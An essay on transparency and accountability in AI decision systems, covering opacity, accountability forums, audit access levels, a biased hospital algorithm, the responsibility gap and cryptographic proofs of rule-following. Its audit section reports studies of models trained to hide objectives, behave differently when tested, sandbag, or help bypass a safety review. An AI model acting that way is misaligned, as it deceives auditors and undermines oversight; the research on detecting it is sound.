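# Transparency as a Condition of Accountability in AI, and the Difficulty of Explaining Real-Time Decisions to Users

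## What transparency and accountability mean for a machine that decides

Computer systems now help decide who gets a loan, which defendants stay in jail until trial and when a car should brake. Many writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that these systems should be transparent, so that outsiders can find out how they reach their decisions. They usually argue that accountability depends on it, because if nobody can see how a machine decided, nobody can judge whether it behaved ethically or hold the responsible person or company to account.

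*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), a position paper that grew out of a week of discussion among philosophers and engineers, argues that people find it hard to trust a machine unless they have some understanding of what it is doing and why. It also argues that without transparency, it is very difficult to tell who is responsible when a machine does not behave as people expect.

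In the same paper, Charisi and colleagues write that a complex learned system may extract a million features from its input and give each one its own weight. An explanation short enough for a person to read will name only the few most important features. They compare this to telling a small child that babies come from a store, and conclude that any human-friendly explanation of a sufficiently complex system must be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie".

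The two statements are hard to reconcile. If accountability depends on seeing how the machine decides, and every account that a lay person can read is partly false, then accountability to lay people looks hopeless for the most complex systems. But "lie" is too strong a word. A list of five leading factors can be true but incomplete, and how badly it misleads depends on how much of the result the omitted factors account for and what the reader wants the list for. To go further, we need to say what sort of thing is making the decision and what "transparency" and "accountability" mean.

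### Decision functions

A decision function is the rule, written by hand or learned from data, that turns a system's inputs into a decision or action. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a simple mathematical form. A list of numbers x represents a person and might encode age, income and credit history. A decision rule is any function d that takes x and returns 0 or 1, where each value stands for one of two actions, such as granting or denying a loan, or releasing or detaining a defendant.

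In practice the rule often has two steps. A model first computes a score s(x), which is meant to approximate the true risk r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that someone with attributes x will default on the loan, say, or commit a violent crime if released. The system then compares the score with a fixed threshold t:

d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and d(x) = 0 if s(x) < t.

If a bank sets the threshold t at 0.10, everyone whose estimated chance of default is ten per cent or more gets an output of 1, which means refusal. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) describes threshold rules as common in practice. It also defines a variant with two cut-offs, in which, for example, only people whose scores fall between the two receive the favourable decision.

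The machine usually learns how to compute the score. A developer collects past cases whose outcomes are known, such as old loans with records of whether each borrower repaid. A learning algorithm starts with more or less arbitrary weights on the inputs, computes a score for every past case, compares the scores with what happened, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The final weights are not set by hand, and in a large model nobody could explain what most of them are for.

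But people choose nearly everything around the weights, including the outcome to predict, the past cases to learn from, the inputs and the threshold. These choices can matter more than the weights. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of crime prediction. Police in the United States often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same low-level offences, so a model that learns from arrest records can systematically overstate the risk that members of minorities will reoffend. An outsider who knows only that the developer trained the model on arrests can spot this problem.

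The software that drives a car has the same structure, with sensor readings as inputs and steering or braking commands as outputs. It is a real-time decision function, meaning it runs repeatedly on changing inputs and must produce each output within a fixed, short time.

### Where opacity comes from, and what disclosure can do about it

Engineers call a system a black box when its inputs and outputs are visible but its working is hidden or not understood. "Hidden" and "not understood" are different conditions, and the researcher Jenna Burrell separated them in a typology that much of the later literature repeats. As Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) relay it, opacity has three sources:

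- Secrecy. The owner conceals how the system works, to protect intellectual property or to stop people from gaming it. Sometimes the people concerned do not even know that an algorithm is judging them.
- Lack of technical literacy. The information may be there for the taking, but most people cannot read code or follow a statistical model.
- The scale and form of learned models. A model may hold millions of interdependent values, in a mathematical form that does not correspond to human concepts, and specialists cannot follow it either.

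These can occur together in a single case, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) points out that they affect both the model and the whole process around it (the data, procedures and surrounding systems).

Disclosure solves only one of the three problems, secrecy. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a clear case of secrecy. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) describes it as a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess if trade-secret protection did not prevent it. Forcing the company to disclose its files would restore oversight.

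Disclosure does much less about illiteracy, because people cannot read the documents they are given. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes better education in computational thinking and independent experts to advise those affected. These experts still need the documents, so disclosure is necessary, but someone also has to explain them. Publishing a learned model's weights does very little to make the model itself less opaque, because the reader gets a million numbers. The paper's main approach to this problem is to use a different kind of model that people can interpret, even though it may be less accurate.

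The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) think that this last kind of opacity has had too much attention. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, they observe that the organisation deploying an opaque model chose it, and that it often performs only slightly better than a more explainable one. They add that even the owner of an inscrutable model can usefully disclose what the system is designed to achieve, what data it learned from, and how its errors fall across social groups. Such disclosure is useful, but it does not explain individual decisions. A regulator can use error rates to judge whether a lending model treats applicants as a group tolerably well, but an applicant cannot learn from them why the bank refused her.

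Rost also adds forms of opacity missing from Burrell's typology. The most troubling is that advanced AI models can often detect when someone is testing them and then behave differently. An evaluator with full access to such a model's weights and training records may still be unable to predict what it will do in ordinary use. A credit score does not pose this problem, because it responds the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Rost was the only rater and covered just six cases, and offers the scheme as a set of hypotheses.

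### Accountability

Accountability began as bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, follows the idea back to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. The direction has since reversed, and now citizens expect those in authority to give the account. Bovens complains that the word has become a dustbin for good intentions and proposes a narrow definition, which has these parts:

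- an actor, who may be a person or an organisation;
- a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist;
- a duty on the actor to explain and justify its conduct to that forum;
- the forum's power to ask questions and pass judgement;
- the possibility that the actor will face consequences.

The consequences need not be fines or prison. An ombudsman often has no power to punish and still secures redress, and bad publicity can end a career. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because this separates being held to account from merely providing information. Bovens's companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this institutional sense from a looser one in which "accountable" is praise for a virtuous official or organisation. Much writing about "accountable AI" switches between the two senses. The institutional sense is the useful one here, because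 one can check whether an arrangement meets it.

When a machine decides, the definition puts the duty on people. A court ruling has no consequences for a lending model, so the actor must be the bank that uses the model or the firm that built it. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, warns that so many people take part in designing, producing and deploying an AI system that it may be difficult to pinpoint who is accountable for a result.

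Transparency is one requirement of accountability. Bovens considers open government a very important prerequisite because forums need information, but does not equate it with accountability because openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed. Charisi and colleagues concede the same point in a footnote. A company can publish its source code, for example, without having to answer anyone's questions. According to Rost, a forum needs both the knowledge to understand the conduct and the institutional power to impose consequences. More disclosure can improve the forum's knowledge but does not give it that power.

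### Transparency of what, to whom, for what

Hayes and colleagues define transparency as a state of affairs in which the information available to an audience about something is sufficient for a particular purpose. The question "Is this system transparent?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies what should be transparent, to whom, and for what purpose.

They distinguish transparency from openness, which is an attitude. An open organisation can publish everything in a form that no outsider can use. A secretive one can become more transparent against its will, as the US National Security Agency did when Edward Snowden leaked its files. Transparency requires that the information exists and that the audience can obtain it, understand it and find the answer to its question in it. These conditions can fail separately. When a civil society group asks to see a crime-prediction model and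 the owner refuses, the information exists but the group can't obtain it. A company that puts a crucial fact in a footnote of a long digital report has in a sense released it, though few people will find it.

Public statements about AI ethics have seldom been specific about what transparency requires. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies, most of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle, though this count is generous because it includes documents that spoke of explainability, interpretability, disclosure or simply communication. The guidelines varied greatly on what organisations should disclose. Some called for the source code, and others for the limits of the system, the evidence for using it, the name of whoever was responsible,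 or just the fact that AI was in use. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while proposals for technical fixes came mostly from the private sector.

### The audiences and what each needs

End users are people without technical training who operate or rely on a system, and their needs are practical. The owner of a care robot may have to choose how much privacy it should respect, and Charisi and colleagues want the robot to show what would happen under each setting. Someone who must take over from a self-driving car in situations the autopilot cannot handle needs to know beforehand how the car will behave in them. A passenger who never drives still needs a way to find out why the car has stopped in the middle of the road.

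Decision subjects are the people a system makes decisions about, and they may never have used it themselves. A loan applicant wants to know whether the bank had its facts right and what would change the decision, and in some places the law gives applicants a claim to an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg note that applicants can use what they learn to correct errors, improve their finances, or make their application look better without lowering their credit risk. Companies cite this last use as a reason for secrecy, and sometimes their concern is sincere.

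Regulators and accident investigators need much more detail, at different times. A regulator checks a system against a standard before it goes on sale, and Charisi and colleagues suggest that manufacturers encode a robot's ethical rules in a standard, readable format for this purpose. After an accident, an investigator needs to know what was happening inside the machine just before it, so Charisi and colleagues also call for a robot equivalent of the flight recorder.

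Courts depend on lawyers and expert witnesses, who must understand the machine's rules, the process it used to apply them and any data it recorded. Charisi and colleagues expect the process in particular to cause trouble, because manufacturers may regard it as their property.

Whether the public wants a given kind of system at all is a question that comes before all of these. To answer it, people need to know how well such systems work and whom they harm, and the reasons behind any single decision help little.

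Cofone and Strandburg add competitors as another, unintended audience. Anything a company discloses to the public also reaches its rivals, and members of the public may later apply for loans themselves. They propose sending different information through different channels, for instance by showing sensitive details only to an oversight body. They want lawmakers to ask what to disclose, to whom and when, instead of whether to disclose.

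How useful an explanation is depends on who needs it, which bears on the charge that every readable explanation is a lie. A short list of the leading factors may be all a loan applicant needs to spot a mistake in the file, but it is nearly useless to an investigator trying to reconstruct a crash.

### Explanation and justification

Bovens's actor has to both explain and justify. Explaining means saying why a system produced a particular output, while justifying means saying why the decision, or the use of the system that made it, was acceptable.

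Corbett-Davies and Goel recount a case that shows how much transparency and accountability can differ. In 1955 the Duke Power Company made a high school diploma a condition for promotion, which drastically limited the number of black employees who were eligible. This decision function had one input and used no computer, so a single sentence could have given an employee without a diploma a complete and accurate explanation. In 1971 the US Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and ruled it illegal.

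In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) argues that accountable decision-makers owe the people affected by their systems' decisions a justification of the outputs, and looks to political philosophy for the principles on which it should rest. Leslie expects developers to let people examine how the team designed and deployed a system and interpret its individual decisions, and considers a project justifiable only if people can do both.

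The distinction matters because a faithful explanation may not reveal the wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants, so it estimates risk from the applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If applicants of every group within a neighbourhood default at similar rates, the bank's scores will match actual default rates on average, but it can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. "Your neighbourhood has a high default rate" would then be a true and complete explanation of each refusal. To see what the bank did wrong, a forum would have to learn what other data it could have used and why it left them out.

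## Why outputs alone may not show whether a decision was ethical

Imagine a second bank that also scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, but only because it has no other data. It refuses exactly the same people as the bank that wants to avoid minority applicants. The two lists of refusals are identical, yet most people would judge the banks very differently. The argument for looking inside machines extends this thought to the decision function itself:

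1. Whether a decision was ethical often depends on the reasons for it, as well as on its effects.
2. Two decision functions that respond to different reasons can give the same outputs on every case that anyone has tested.
3. The tested outputs therefore do not settle which reasons were at work.
4. So an assessor has to see how the system works inside.

A machine's "reason" here is just a feature of the situation that its output depends on. A lending model refuses someone because of a low income if it would have accepted them with a higher one. Having a reason in this sense doesn't require the model to have thoughts.

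A strict utilitarian judges an action by its effects rather than the reasons behind it, and would want a record of who gained and who suffered. Charisi and colleagues observe that an engineer who makes a learning system attend to consequences instead of motives has in effect already picked a moral theory. The same is true of an auditor who only counts harms. Reasons are still useful to a utilitarian, though, because they help predict what the system will do next.

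### Two cars that brake

Suppose that one car brakes when a person is in the road and another brakes when it reaches a marked crossing. There are four possible situations:

| Person in the road? | Marked crossing? | Car that brakes for people | Car that brakes at crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brakes | Brakes |
| No | No | Drives on | Drives on |
| No | Yes | Drives on | Brakes |
| Yes | No | Brakes | Drives on |

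A self-driving car that brakes only at crossings can pass the same test as one that brakes for pedestrians. If the test route has a pedestrian on every crossing and nobody anywhere else, the two cars behave identically however many laps they drive. An empty crossing would reveal the difference, but a tester might mistake the first car's unnecessary braking for caution. The difference becomes dangerous when someone crosses elsewhere, because the first car won't brake for them.

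Even after extensive testing, a system's outputs can fit many different decision functions. A system with ten yes-or-no inputs and two possible outputs can face 2^10 = 1,024 situations. If a tester checks 1,000 of them, the system could still give either output in each of the remaining 24, so 2^24, or about 16.8 million, decision functions fit the test results. A car's camera supplies far more than ten inputs, so testing leaves far more situations unchecked.

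The example supports the first three steps of the argument but exposes a gap before the last one. A tester who suspects that the car responds to crossings can put a dummy in the road away from any crossing. One run would then tell the cars apart without anyone inspecting the inside of either. The tester must first have that suspicion, which could come from looking inside the car or from choosing tests more cleverly. Testing can reveal no difference between two systems only if they would behave identically in every possible situation, and then the difference between them matters only to someone who cares about reasons for their own sake.

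### What auditors can miss

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by the auditor's access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access also lets them see the weights and the activity inside the network, and retrain it. Some levels of access fall between these two. Auditors with what the paper calls outside-the-box access can see the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

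Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because, as the cars illustrate, there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule failures out without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the outputs for only the tested cases and leave the flaw in place.

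The paper gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Using outputs alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internals (white-box access), the auditor could check whether the network's activity contains information about whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no method can recover that information, the model cannot be pandering to the user's politics. This would be much stronger evidence, but in practice an auditor can only report that a particular method failed to find the information, and a better method might succeed. The paper is a survey and an argument, and does not include an experiment comparing audits with and without internal access.

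*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system yields concrete evidence about it, regardless of how it works internally, and auditors can do this before anyone is harmed. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The advanced models Rost describes are an exception because they can detect a test.

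In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover a reason that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, trained it further not to reveal that objective, and asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as sycophancy towards the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. The model therefore pursued high scores, and good answers only incidentally. Three of the four teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

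Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later game of the same kind, which shows why such an objective is hard to infer from outputs. The target was a version of the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor could see and list all the habits and still not know what connected them, or what the model would do in a situation the list didn't cover.

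Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective. This result does not show how much looking inside the model helped, because the teams' techniques included both sparse autoencoders, which break the activity inside a network into features that people can label, and ways of prompting the model that require no access to its internals.

### A biased health-care algorithm

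The main evidence on the other side comes from American hospitals, which use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra-care programmes with dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its risk scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

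The researchers then linked the scores to the patients' health records. If a score means the same thing for everyone, patients with equal scores should on average be equally ill, whatever their race. In symbols, with H for a patient's illness and R for the score:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

The equation did not hold, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and tests for diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital automatically put forward rose from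 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Finding the bias required health records, since the scores alone would have revealed very little, but it did not require knowing how the algorithm computed those scores. The records and scores were not enough to explain the bias, so Obermeyer and colleagues also used the algorithm's inputs and the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, which outsiders rarely have. They write that without such information researchers can only guess at the mechanism.

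That quantity was the cost of a patient's care over the following year. If H stands for cost instead of illness, the equation roughly holds. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who judged the algorithm by cost would have passed it. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and the researchers point to barriers to care and distrust of the health system as likely causes. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though race was not among the inputs.

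The researchers then trained their own algorithms on the same data to see how much the choice of target mattered. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

This study is sometimes a poor fit for the debate about black boxes, because neither of the kinds of access that the two sides favour explained the bias. The outputs did not explain it, and the algorithm's weights would have shown only a competent predictor of costs. The developer's decision to predict costs explained the bias, and in Casper and colleagues' terms that is outside-the-box information. The decision was not obviously malicious, since one aim of the programme was to save money and predicting costs was standard in the industry.

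### Audits with and without internal access

Three comparisons from 2026 tested more directly whether looking inside an AI system helps auditors. On the whole, those who worked from outputs did at least as well as those who looked inside.

The largest difference is in AuditBench. Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then named ten possible behaviours, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right.

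With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools worked without access to the target model's internals. In the most successful, a second model wrote a variety of opening passages and the target continued them outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with tougher training against disclosure, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

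One of the 14 behaviours was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. It resembles the car that fails only away from crossings, because an auditor who never claims to work for Anthropic will never see it. None of the internal tools helped to find it, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model produced users who said they were from Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated such people. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

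So a black-box method can supply the suspicion a tester needs, but it requires more access than an ordinary customer has, because these tools control the format of the conversation in ways a chat window does not allow. The internal tools' poor results also reflect how the agent used them. In some runs, a tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, which was a good clue that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

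Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran an experiment closer to the two cars. They trained 720 small language models, each on a random yes-or-no rule that used between one and four of ten labelled inputs. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low and logging is off. An auditing program saw a model's answers to ten cases and had to predict the model's answers to other cases.

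When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the program predicted 75.0 per cent of new answers correctly from the ten cases alone. The best internal tool, which estimates how much each input contributed to the answer, raised this to 79.7 per cent. Several other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. When the researchers had trained the models to explain themselves honestly, the program predicted 81.8 per cent correctly by reading the explanations, compared with 79.4 per cent using the best internal tool. However, an auditor does not know in advance whether a model's explanations are honest.

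The same tool improved predictions only a little, but it made the auditing program much better at identifying the inputs that a rule used. The program's score on this task rose from 61.6 to 78.4, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed inputs and wrong ones. This result best supports the argument for looking inside, because the tool gave a considerably better account of the reasons.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add to prediction:

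0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the set of cases the auditor has seen, V is any explanation the model gives, and W is the report from the internal tool. A is the best accuracy achievable with the information in the brackets. I measures how much information W adds about Y, the answer to a new case X, beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the earlier cases and the explanation already contain everything relevant to the new answer, I is zero and looking inside the model cannot improve the prediction. This limit applies only to prediction, so it does not count against the view that reasons matter in themselves.

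In both experiments the researchers had planted the behaviour, which may make a difference. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. When Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code for generating random numbers, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. It had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

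The researchers reached these findings about reasons by changing inputs and watching outputs. They then tested whether three tools that read the model's internals would help an AI agent predict which changes would matter. None did better than reading the conversation. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output contained an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had a real effect.

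The design favours outputs, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. They could only score the tools on behaviour whose cause can be found by changing the prompt, but internal tools would be most valuable where no such experiment is available, such as when checking whether a model recognised that it was in a test without mentioning it. Auditors are not yet good at this kind of problem with any form of access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after it was also allowed to retrain them.

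Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and matched how strongly the models showed each quirk. How easily internal tools could find a quirk still depended heavily on the training method, and the most realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to read. Success on a planted objective, including the one in the 2025 audit, may therefore make internal tools look better than they would on a flaw that arose by accident.

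### What an assessor can learn from outputs

Outputs are a good guide to how often a system does harm. If a car brakes correctly in 3,000 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in a thousand. (With no failures in n independent tests, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) This assumes that the tests resemble real driving. If only one encounter in 5,000 happens away from a marked crossing, the sample will more likely than not contain none, and a car that brakes only at crossings will then pass.

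An assessor can also measure differences between groups from the outside, if they know what happened to the people concerned and choose the right metric. Leslie considers opacity deeply problematic where data may carry traces of discrimination. The hospital study suggests that in such cases access to outcomes can matter more than access to the model. A regulator who could demand only one would often do better to ask for the outcomes.

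Behaviour in untested situations is harder to assess. An engineer who has written a system's rules by hand can sometimes prove that it meets a requirement in every possible run. Charisi and colleagues note that testing is less exhaustive than such a proof, and they consider certifying learned systems a major challenge. An assessor of a learned system has to rely on well-chosen tests, and can use tools that examine the system's internals to find more things to test.

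Experiments with changed inputs can reveal many of a system's reasons, as renaming the variables did. They work when the assessor can guess which feature to change and the system does not behave differently under test. It is much harder to establish this way that a single goal, such as getting a high score from the reward model, connects many separate behaviours, because each behaviour has its own innocent explanation.

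Inspecting a model may not reveal the motives of the people who built or chose it. The two banks from the start of this section could have different motives and still run the same model with the same weights. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at what data each bank had and at what its staff wrote when they decided to use only the neighbourhood.

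## Whether anyone can be held accountable without transparency

The staff messages that would distinguish the two banks would also show an investigator whom to question. If accountability means, as Bovens defines it, answering to a forum that can impose consequences, then judging a decision is only part of it. The forum also has to find the actor, learn what happened and enforce a penalty or remedy. Each task needs different information, and much of it is held outside the model.

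### What a forum needs to know

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with software that scans their CVs. Her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, and she has neither the training to know its limits nor the time to assess candidates herself. Suppose she uses it for a post it doesn't suit, and a good candidate doesn't get the job as a result.

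To find out who should answer for this, a forum needs the managers' instructions, the training records and the contract with the software company, not the model's weights. Loi and Spielkamp point out that the candidate may be entitled to answers from the personnel department but not from the officer's boss or the developer. The forum would then be questioning the officer, who knows least. Even if she gave her reasons truthfully, they would be worthless, because she doesn't know why the software ranks people as it does.

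To learn what happened, the forum needs the CV as the software read it, the version of the software in use, the score, and an account of what the officer did with the score. How much of this it can get depends on what somebody recorded at the time.

The information a forum needs to judge the decision depends on the standard it applies. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, want anyone who calls for accountability to specify who is accountable, to whom, for what and by which standards. If the standard is that the city must not reject qualified women more often than qualified men, the forum needs the outcomes for both groups. If the standard forbids using an applicant's sex as a reason, it needs evidence of what the score depended on. If the charge is negligence, it needs to know what tests the managers ran before they bought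 the software.

Imposing consequences mostly takes power, and the law can make someone pay when nobody has explained anything. Under strict liability, a manufacturer owes compensation for the harm a defective product does, however careful the manufacturer was. This gives victims a remedy, but it falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense because nobody has to justify anything. Victims also still need some information, since they usually have to show that the product was defective. This is easy when a candle explodes, but for a ranking model it may take records that the developer keeps secret.

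### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that there may be nobody it would be fair to blame for what a learning machine does. He starts from the condition that a person is responsible for an action only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives in light of them. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, so she is responsible for the results as long as it works as described. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

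Matthias then imagines a ninety-floor office tower with sixteen lifts, run by software that keeps learning from the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the software learns to leave idle lifts there, and afterwards it has to unlearn this. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. One day an executive waits half an hour for a lift and misses a meeting, at great cost to her company. The building's operator gave no command that caused this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, since the software had changed its own settings after installation. An engineer might be able to prove that the average wait will eventually approach its minimum, but that would not predict how long a particular person will wait on a particular day. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the operator or the manufacturer responsible. Society must therefore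 give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The lift's unpredictability is distinct from opacity. Even if an engineer could read all the software's rules today, nobody could say what they would be next month, because they depend on next month's passengers. Conversely, a model that has stopped learning may be completely opaque and still give the same answer to the same input every time.

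Opacity widens the gap before anything goes wrong, because the maker cannot inspect the product for faults. Matthias contrasts neural networks with expert systems, older programs that store knowledge as explicit rules, which an engineer can read and correct. The engineer cannot see what a neural network has stored or, more importantly, what is missing. Interpretability tools now recover some of this information, but the audits in the previous section show that the results are patchy.

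Opacity also makes responsibility harder to assign after an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that the more complex the system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible. If nobody can reconstruct the cause, nobody can tell a careless developer from a careful but unlucky one. Some apparent responsibility gaps may therefore be cases in which someone was to blame but the system's opacity hid it.

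The gap is also narrower than Matthias's conclusion suggests, because it concerns blame for one particular thing a machine did, and a forum can ask about much else. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. A patient frightened for weeks by a false alarm may find nobody to blame for it. But the designers chose the balance between the two kinds of error, and a forum can make a hospital defend that balance without anyone looking inside the network.

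Matthias argues that simple, verifiable programs cannot handle traffic control or automated diagnosis, anticipating the objection that nobody has to use learning machines. His argument may justify using some kind of learning system, but it does not justify using a particular system with no more testing than it had.

### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing an organisation's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability, although it is the obvious thing for a forum to demand if it needs information.

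Transparency is not sufficient for accountability. Even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code. With a learned system, the code may show only the method of learning, not the resulting rule. Some systems update themselves after every decision, so whatever the owner discloses is out of date by the time anyone reads it. Publishing a rule also does not show that the organisation used it. A traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search can read the whole selection program and still wonder whether an official just picked her out. Disclosure can also help people game the system, as when tax cheats learn which signs of fraud to avoid.

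Kroll and colleagues argue that publication is not necessary, and describe how an organisation can prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. The proof establishes what they call procedural regularity, which means that the organisation fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

Their method relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The organisation feeds a file and a secret key into a standard procedure, which produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the file from the string. If the organisation later hands over the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the string, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that would match. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple kind, a checker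 issues a series of random challenges, and someone making a false claim can prepare for only half of the possible ones, so their chance of passing twenty challenges is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Some applicants suspect that the government rigs it, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who assume they must have worked for American agencies. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management did produce wrong results at first. Publishing the software would not have settled anyone's doubts. It drew fresh random numbers from the computer every time it ran, so nobody could rerun it and get the same winners, and the State Department could not publish the list of applicants without invading their privacy. The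 proposed design works like this:

1. Long before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its software. From then on it cannot change the program without being caught.
2. It publishes a commitment to the data in all the applications.
3. It obtains a random starting number, called a seed, from a source it does not control, such as a public ceremony with numbered balls. The software computes all its other "random" numbers from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same winners.
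4. It runs the software and announces the results.
5. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications and the seed, gives those results.
6. If someone challenges the draw, a court can order the department to hand over the software, the data and the keys, and check them against the published strings.

In symbols, let P be the rule, x the inputs, r the seed and y the outcome. The public sees the commitments to P and x, and the proof establishes that

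y = P(x, r)

without revealing P or x. In a case where the outcome is also private, such as a decision to audit someone's taxes, the authority can publish a commitment to y as well.

A government could use the same method for processes far more secret than a lottery. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for surveillance orders in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they do and prove that their actions are consistent with one another's. The method is harder to apply to learned models because the proofs take a lot of computing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a project whose proofs worked for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, but which left larger models and more efficient proofs to future research.

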